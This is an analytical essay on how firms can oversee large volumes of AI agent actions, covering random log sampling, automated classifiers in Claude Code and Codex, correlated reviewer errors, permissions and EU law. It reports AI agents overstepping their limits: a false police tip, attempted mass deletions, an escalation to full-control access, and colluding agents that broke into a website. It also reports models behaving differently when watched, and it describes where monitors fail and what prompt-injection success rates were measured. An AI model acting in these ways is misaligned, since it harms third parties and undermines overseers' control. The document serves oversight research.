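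Deterrence can work on anyone who has something to lose and some control over the outcome. That includes contractors, developers who set up agents, and companies that sell them. It also includes reviewers, who have more reason to read what they approve if a colleague rechecks a random sample of their approvals. Deterrence works less well on an outside attacker who can try again from another account, and it cannot prevent honest mistakes.

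An AI agent has no job or savings to lose if a reviewer catches it misbehaving. Developers can train a model to avoid behavior that reviewers have found, but this training corrects the model afterwards and doesn't depend on it fearing being caught. Still, models sometimes behave differently when they appear to believe that they are being watched. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude had to judge whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios from that research. Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 follow-up questions about one of the security incidents, and the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

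Neither result shows how a model would respond to a 5 percent chance of review, since Anthropic didn't vary that chance. But both suggest that a model can behave better in tests than in real use. Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling logs at random after the work is done, because nothing during the task indicates whether anyone will read a particular log.

### The false police tip and the cost of delay

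On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness statement about a real unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a police page with a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page.

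Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as the company acknowledged in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic said it notified them as soon as it finished its technical review.

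Anthropic's logs contained a record of the tip all along. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and ending with "lower-risk" ones such as the random-website task. That order was sensible given the limited time. But when reviewers work strictly from the highest risk to the lowest, they can take months to discover that a task they thought harmless is not. Reading a few random logs from every category each week would help them find such mistakes sooner.

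Such a sample would probably still have missed the tip itself. If it covered 1 percent of the logs, it would have had a 99 percent chance of missing it. It would have had a better chance of finding other unwanted form submissions. Citing press reports, Novaknown describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. A 1 percent sample of individual actions would have had an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the 20, and a 10 percent sample would have had an 88 percent chance. If reviewers had promptly found the May application or the July tip, Anthropic might have changed its instructions before August.

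The damage from a repeated fault grows with the delay:

harmful actions before the fix = harmful actions per day × (days until someone finds the fault + days until someone fixes it)

Reviewing a small sample promptly can prevent more damage than reviewing everything late. In the invoice example, where the agent makes 50 errors a day, reviewers who read a 1 percent sample every day find their first error after about two days on average, when the agent has sent 100 wrong invoices. If they instead read every log, but only after 72 days, the agent has sent 3,600 wrong invoices by the time they find one.

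Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this case and similar ones had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but the police department's spam filter, not a safeguard at Anthropic, kept it from investigators. If a detective had acted on the false statement the next morning, even a daily review of every log might have come too late. Preventing that kind of harm requires a check before the action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes such a check for another danger, a model aggressively trying to escape a test environment. When software detects this, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

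## Using AI to review AI actions

A programmer who tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches" may mean only the versions of the code on their own machine. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Only software can check every such command in advance without delaying the agent.

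### How Claude Code and Codex check an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead immediately, and the user can inspect them later in the project's version history. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and handovers to subagents, go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them.

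The classifier first gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the firm or switching off logs, and firms can add their own. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorized the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion on the server.

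A blocked agent receives the reason and tries another approach. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account, and the classifier stopped it. After repeated blocks, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends if no user is present. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in this mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

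OpenAI's Codex works by default in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can act freely. A separate reviewing agent decides whether Codex may do something outside the sandbox, such as reach the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how this works in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person if approval were manual. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

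| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most actions other than reading, searching and edits inside the project | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those that leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
| When the agent has to stop | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

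Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides most tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in the web pages and files that an agent reads (prompt injection). OpenAI's *Auto-review* shows the reviewer both and lets it look up missing facts.

Hiding tool results can hide facts the classifier needs to judge an action. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't see whose job it is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge the same recorded actions. Even when the models had clear rules about whose jobs the agent could cancel, they let through 60 percent of forbidden cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, and 4 percent when they could.

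### Capacity that grows with the number of actions

A firm can add automated review as fast as it can buy inference. Suppose a classifier runs on a cheap model at the list prices of Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For each action, it reads 20,000 cached tokens and 500 new ones and gives a one-word answer, which costs about 0.23 cents in total. If 8.5 percent of actions need a second review with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the average cost per action rises to 0.3 cents.

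At that price, checking a million actions a day costs about $3,000. Having people spend two minutes on each action would cost $2 million. If inference then became five times cheaper and the agents took five times as many actions, automated review would still cost $3,000 a day, but human review would cost $10 million. Automated review therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of what the agents cost. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's tokens.

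### How much automated review catches

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. It blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

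In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully approved each action. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the software blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6 percent, which suggests that few users are that careful.

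Among sessions of real work that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If its systems flagged 1 percent of sessions in both modes, serious harm occurred in 2.4 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions and 6.3 of every 10,000 manual ones. But if they flagged 3 percent of auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer, the auto mode figure would be 7.2, and manual approval would look slightly safer. People about to change a live database may also prefer manual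 approval, which would make that mode look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test provides better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer than about Anthropic's, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without any reviewer, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Without Auto-review or a sandbox, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded against Sol, so the two together prevented about 70 percent of the successful attacks. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.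 Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

The independent test by Yang and colleagues produced much worse results. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, 128 maintenance tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. A user might ask for old files to be deleted, for instance, without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The automated reviewers let through 54 percent of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

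| | Catch rate, vague request | Catch rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, vague request | False alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 74 to 80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

No reviewer could have known most of these limits from the vague requests, so the first column partly measures missing information. A user who looked at the same command might have recognized a colleague's files. The numbers are also small. Claude Code's reviewer judged only 24 forbidden actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the same vague requests, so an automated reviewer can evidently judge the same action differently from one round to the next.

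### A million actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The automated reviewer catches 89 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest. These rates come from different tests and different versions of Anthropic's classifier, so the example is only a rough guide.

The software stops 89 harmful actions and misses 11. It also flags about 4,000 harmless ones. If it escalates every flagged action to a person, only about 2 percent of what the reviewers see is harmful. At two minutes each, the false alarms alone take 133 hours to review, which is a full working day for 17 people.

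| Actions per day | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 | 4,000 | 17 |
| 10 million | 110 | 40,000 | 167 |
| 100 million | 1,100 | 400,000 | 1,667 |

The software reduces the human workload about 245-fold, but the remaining work still grows in proportion to the number of actions. If that number rose fivefold a year, then after three and a half years the firm would need as many reviewers as it would have needed at the start without the software. If the volume rose tenfold, the firm would have to lower the false alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.04 percent to keep the same 17 people, and raise the catch rate from 89 to 98.9 percent to keep the number of misses at 11.

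A reviewer that misses fewer harmful actions usually flags more harmless ones. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's quick first answer missed only 6.6 percent of harmful actions but flagged 8.5 percent of harmless ones. A firm with a million actions a day that escalated all of those flags would catch about ten more harmful actions a day than with the full two-step check, but it would also get 81,000 more false alarms. Reviewing those would cost $162,000, or almost $16,000 for each additional harmful action caught, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. OpenAI accepted a slightly lower catch rate when it trained a model to review code, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

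Neither Claude Code nor Codex sends every flag to a person. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, and people become involved only when it can't find another way. In OpenAI's illustration, 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. At that ratio, a million actions a day would produce 300 questions, about ten hours' work. The number of questions also grows with the volume of actions, but from a much lower starting point.

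Escalating fewer actions to reviewers may even be safer. Anthropic's testers refused only 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the software would have blocked. If reviewers did no better with the 89 harmful actions in the example, they would approve 76, and the firm would stop 13 a day instead of 89. The testers didn't know that the software would have blocked these commands, and a warning with a reason would probably have made them more careful. But with about 45 false alarms for every real one, reviewers would soon learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

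### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

The 89 percent catch rate was measured on dangerous commands that researchers wrote. An agent's own mistakes may be harder to catch, because a similar model may miss the same problems the agent missed. In the versions that Yang and colleagues tested, one Claude model reviewed another, one GPT model reviewed another, and Qwen Code used the same model to act and to review. Catalini and colleagues expected such arrangements to create false confidence, and several later studies provide evidence of how large the problem might be.

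Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

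*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

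A model is also too lenient when it judges its own action in the same conversation where it acted. In one test in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if it saw the code in a new conversation. Claude Code and Codex both use a separate model call for review, which should avoid most of this bias but doesn't remove blind spots that come from training.

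Using a model from another company seems the obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on how often each reviewer misses a harmful action, m₁ and m₂, and on the correlation r between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that gives, in these terms,

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 11 of 100 harmful actions and their errors are independent (r = 0), both will miss the same 1.2 actions on average. If their errors are identical (r = 1), the second reviewer will catch none of the actions the first one missed.

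Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation by having 15 openly available models judge whether the same statements were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If these values applied to the reviewers in the example, two models of the same family would miss 4.7 harmful actions, and two from different families would miss 3.8. A second reviewer would be well worth its 0.3 cents, but it would matter little whether it came from the same family as the first. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs, but with another way of reading the judgments, mixed pairs accepted more.

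Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

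The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. A firm that treats a unanimous vote as proof of safety would let such cases through.

In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found an equally low number of effective votes, 2.6 from 21 judges, but its panel beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. This difference is larger than the one Gorbett and colleagues found, so the value of mixing families seems to depend on the task.

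*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests AI review on material closer to the work of agents. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheap model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

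None of these studies measured how often a reviewer misses an agent's harmful actions because it shares the agent's blind spot. Most used test questions or short statements, and many of the models were old by late 2026. The studies give good reason to doubt that models' errors are independent, but the exact correlations may not hold for newer models reviewing agent actions.

### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment

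A record of what a command did when it ran doesn't depend on a model's understanding of the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, then shows the reviewing model a short report of the effects. In one test, the user had asked the agent to use a ready-made tool to put a project on a test server. The tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which was what the user had requested, but the report showed the overwritten file. In another case, the report showed that a database update had deleted three tables.

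Including the report raised the cost of reviewing each task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and the median review took about three seconds either way. The method works only for effects that a sandbox can reproduce, so it can show that a command deletes a file but not how a customer will react to an email.

Automated tests offer a similar check on code. OpenAI found that its code reviewer caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it could run the code and see the whole project. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and if the agent wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

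### Why people still have to audit the reviewer

The software does not flag the 11 harmful actions it misses each day, so nobody learns of them from its records. A random sample of actions would rarely include any of them, so auditors have to plant test actions, as they would for human reviewers, and trace each known incident back to the decision that allowed it.

Realistic test cases come mostly from people. Anthropic's 52 real examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. As auto mode replaces approval prompts, fewer employees will have the chance to refuse actions, so the supply of examples may shrink just as firms come to depend on the software. Stored examples can also be misleading. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient toward actions they had just taken themselves, so testing a self-reviewing agent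 on other models' actions can make it look more reliable than it is.

Software can do a small part of the audit. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving two reviewers pairs of opposite statements, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y." If both reviewers accept both statements, they have made a shared mistake, and nobody has to know which statement is true to detect it. But this test can't distinguish reviewers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one from reviewers that are right, so someone who knows the answer has to find those errors.

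An auditor who reads the reviewer's reasons can find the causes of its errors, which the error rate doesn't show. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits of each task, Codex's reviewer usually identified forbidden actions as unauthorized. It still approved 16 of the 30 such actions that it rated as medium risk, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. Once someone noticed this, a firm could correct it by changing the reviewer's instructions.

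A new model can also suddenly change the reviewer's behavior. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of forbidden actions it let through fell from 10 of 24 to 1. This happened because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, not because the model judged the actions better. A firm that looked only at the catch rate would have seen a great improvement and missed that, in another set of tasks, the number of permitted actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

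## Reducing the number of actions that need human review

Automated review still leaves people with questions to answer, and the number of questions grows with the number of actions. A firm can slow that growth by having people review larger pieces of work, restricting what its agents can do, or running fewer actions. The law limits how much a firm can reduce human involvement in some uses of AI.

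### Approving plans and results

An agent's pull request contains about 90 actions on average, and approving them at two minutes each would take three hours. A reviewer who spends five minutes on the agent's plan and half an hour on the finished change can review five times as many pull requests in the same time.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But a plan covers many steps, so it also contains more to object to. If users had a 3 percent chance of rejecting each permission request, independent of the others, they would reject at least one of 16 requests about 39 percent of the time. Even if this explained the whole difference, plans would save effort, because users would make one decision instead of 16 and object just as often.

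Rejecting a plan also costs less than rejecting finished work. Suppose the 90 actions cost $4.50 and half an hour's review of the result costs $30. If reviewers reject 39 percent of the results, the wasted actions and review cost an average of about $13.50 per pull request. Reading the plan first costs $5, so it saves money if it prevents more than about 37 percent of that waste. It probably prevents that much when the agent has misunderstood the task, since a misunderstanding often shows in the plan.

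An agent may depart from its plan when a step fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A plan that listed the upload would have looked harmless, and a reviewer could hardly have guessed the fallback. Claude Code's automated check blocked the publication and asked the user what to do next. A firm that approves plans therefore still needs a way to stop an agent that departs from them.

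The finished result shows what an agent produced but not how it did so. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Reviewing only the result suits this task because a wrong price is visible there. At Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents work overnight to raise scores on the company's evaluations and return pull requests by morning. A higher score can come from a better method or from a shortcut that exploits the test, and the reviewer may need the log of the agent's actions to tell which.

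Firms can also give different people different units to review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an operator monitors single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, and developers analyze how the system behaves over time. A compliance officer monitors the communication between operators and developers. Without the compliance officer, an operator might correct the same error every day while the developers, who could fix its cause, never hear about it.

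### Permissions, delays and undo

Limiting what an agent's account permits reduces the number of actions that people need to review, because the agent can't take the actions that are ruled out. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs in about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs that run together on a server. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check caught the commands. An account that could control only the user's own jobs would have protected any jobs that belonged to other people, even if the check had failed.

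Narrow permissions interrupt work, so users tend to widen them. Many Claude Code users, for example, have rules that let almost any code run without a permission prompt. Auto mode does not apply these broad rules. It also blocks some actions regardless of what the user says, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

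In a test environment, an agent can act freely without its mistakes doing damage, as long as it stays inside. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes a test of 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A firm that skips review inside a test environment therefore still has to monitor whether agents get out.

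Firms can also delay an action instead of forbidding it, which gives a person time to veto it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls this veto period a switch and an approval requirement a gate. If nobody responds, an action with a veto period goes ahead, while an action that requires approval does not.

Suppose an agent grants 1,000 refunds a day and one reviewer can check 240. With a gate, the backlog grows by 760 refunds a day. With a 24-hour veto period, every customer waits a day for their money, but no backlog builds up and the reviewer has time to choose the 240 refunds that look most suspicious. The reviewer checks only 24 percent of refunds, but if they notice that the agent has misread the refund policy, the firm can cancel every similar refund that is still waiting.

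An agent can keep working while one of its actions awaits approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which planned actions depend on the one under review and lets the agent continue with the rest. For example, an agent preparing a product launch could hold the email to customers and keep testing the website. If all work stops for each approval, according to the paper, approvals become a bottleneck, which gives organizations a reason to require fewer of them. But if the software overlooks a dependency, the agent may spend hours on work that depends on an action a person then refuses.

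Reviewing an action beforehand is less likely to be worth the cost if the action can be undone. In the earlier break-even example, a $2 review was worthwhile when an error caused a $5,000 loss. If the error is a bad database update that the firm can repair from a backup for $460, including the cost of disruption, the review saves only 41 cents on average. The firm can let the update go ahead and look for problems afterwards.

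A backup helps only if someone finds the problem before the firm deletes the backup. Anthropic discovered the false police tip after 72 days, and a firm that keeps backups for 30 days would have lost its chance to restore data by then. Some harm also occurs before anyone restores the data, and some effects lie outside the firm's control:

| Action | How the firm can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
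| Overwriting a scratch file | Restore the old version | Nothing |
| Changing a live database | Restore a backup | Orders and decisions based on the wrong data |
| Making a payment | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the recipient has spent it |
| Emailing a customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| Publishing secret source code | Take it down | Copies on other people's machines |

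On the scale Anthropic used to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code's classifier is now also given information about which files have unsaved changes, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another.

In Anthropic's API sample, 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. If the same share applies at the firm and it can identify those actions in advance, ten reviewers who together check 2,400 actions a day could approve all of them until the agents' total reached 300,000 actions a day. At that point the reviewers would have no time left for reversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

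### Quotas, fees and spending caps

Until recently, the cost of tokens limited how many agents people ran. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, called this cost a primary constraint on developers who run large numbers of coding agents together. A firm can set such a limit deliberately with a spending cap, but the cap allows more actions whenever prices fall. A budget of $1,000 a day buys 20,000 actions at 5 cents each and 100,000 at 1 cent. To keep the share of actions it reviews from falling, a firm has to cap the number of actions or lower the budget along with the price.

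The effect of a fee per action is harder to predict because it depends on demand. If inference falls from 5 cents to 1 cent, an internal fee of 4 cents keeps the full price at 5 cents and the number of actions unchanged, provided nothing else affects demand. If better models double demand at any given price, holding the number of actions steady requires a full price of 10 cents when the price elasticity of demand is 1, or 20 cents when it is 0.5. A flat fee also discourages cheap, harmless actions more than risky ones that promise a large gain, so the firm would do better to charge more for actions that need review.

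Academic conferences have tried both limiting submissions and requiring extra work from people who submit. Their reviewers read papers rather than agent actions, but face the same imbalance because AI has made papers much easier to write. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, it limited each author to five submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without measures to curb growth. STOC now lists 1,665, which is above the predicted range and more than twice the earlier number.

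The program committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, and most papers need several readers. There might have been more submissions without the limit, so the total doesn't prove that the limit failed. But a limit per author restrains only authors who would have exceeded it, not people who submit their first paper because AI has made writing one easy.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, although fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded that number the year before. According to STOC's committee, ICLR submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000. ICLR also has a limit aimed at newcomers, which allows each author to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of submissions to the 2026 conference had no qualified author. The organizers rejected a quarter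 of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a program committee member as an author.

Such a rule saves reviewers' time but excludes some good work. ICLR acknowledges that many of the newcomers' papers were excellent, and that the limits may constrain junior researchers who have a backlog of good papers. The limits also give qualified reviewers an incentive to put their names on work they didn't do, which would let newcomers get around the limit. Similarly, if a firm set a quota for each developer, developers could get around it by running agents through colleagues' accounts.

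STOC requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without one counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Making the video takes much less effort for an author who understands the work than for one who doesn't. A firm could similarly require developers to explain an agent's change in their own words before asking a colleague to review it. The effort required would rise with the number of changes, however cheap inference became.

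Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, proposed a much stricter limit in September 2026. He called for a ban on large swarms, or groups of agents that work together, because a person can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. The figures on review capacity give this low limit some support, since even one agent can take more actions than a person can check. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much there is to review, because nine agents that run all day can take more actions than a hundred that each run for a minute.

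A ban would also give up useful work. Davenport notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check the proof without following every agent, but it doesn't show everything the agents did. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. Restricting their access to outside data would have addressed that risk without limiting their number. A ban would do little about criminals, who already use swarms to find targets and write malware, according to an Anthropic report that Davenport cites.

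### Software projects that restricted bug reports

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have tried several ways to reduce the number of reports they have to check. In 2019 they started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. According to The Stack, it paid just over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the payments would stop on January 31, 2026. The project explained, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems.

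Invented reports had almost disappeared by spring. Ending the bounty may have discouraged them, and better models may also have produced fewer. But Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, showed in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that reports had returned in large numbers and at higher quality. Each report now takes longer to check, from hours to days, because the maintainers can't dismiss it at a glance. In late October they were receiving about ten a day, which would keep five people busy full time at four hours per report.

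In July the curl project accepted no reports. Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl summer of bliss* that the maintainers needed rest, and that holders of paid support contracts would still get full service. For everyone else, a flaw found on July 1 had to wait until August 3. The maintainers also postponed the next release by two weeks to deal with reports that had piled up. The break reduced their work in July without reducing the number of flaws in curl.

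Refusing reports permanently would be worse. Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that the reports are now typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. Even if curl refuses to list a real flaw in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, the finder can appeal and someone else will list it. The maintainers then have to deal with it anyway, as Stenberg points out in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

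Instead, the project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public in late October. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were in those two categories, and outsiders can now help assess them and check the fixes. Stenberg concedes that each report needs as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. The new policy increases review capacity by spreading the work among more people, but it doesn't reduce the amount of review needed.

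curl now allows each person only two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, attributes the limit to a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand them. Unlike STOC's fixed quota, this limit lets contributors submit more as reviewers work faster, because they can open another pull request as soon as the maintainers have dealt with an earlier one. But it doesn't limit the number of contributors.

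Google has also paused rewards for reporting flaws in its open-source software because of a flood of AI submissions, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). People who find flaws for money may now sell them to attackers, or may search other companies' software, which moves the reports to other reviewers.

### What European law requires

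The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs ordinary software would usually fall outside these categories. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft EU guidelines, firms can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer, because human oversight is a condition for using a high-risk system lawfully.

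Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

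These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software; from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices; and from August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

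Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review each decision. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context. Baum and Laux read this as requiring someone who can correct the system, but who doesn't have to approve every decision. Monitoring can therefore be enough. The article doesn't mention sampling. Reviewing a sample of past logs can improve future decisions, but it can't stop one that has already taken effect, so sampling alone would hardly satisfy the requirement that people be able to override and interrupt the system. A firm could combine sampling with live monitoring and a stop button.

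Even monitoring may be too difficult for people who oversee agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes Article 14 for assuming that people can understand an agent's behavior as it happens, and that stopping the agent or reversing its actions is technically possible. Organizations that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, but the paper notes that this duty doesn't clearly include setting up complex oversight. Under the monitoring requirement in Article 26, they only have to observe the system passively and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise.

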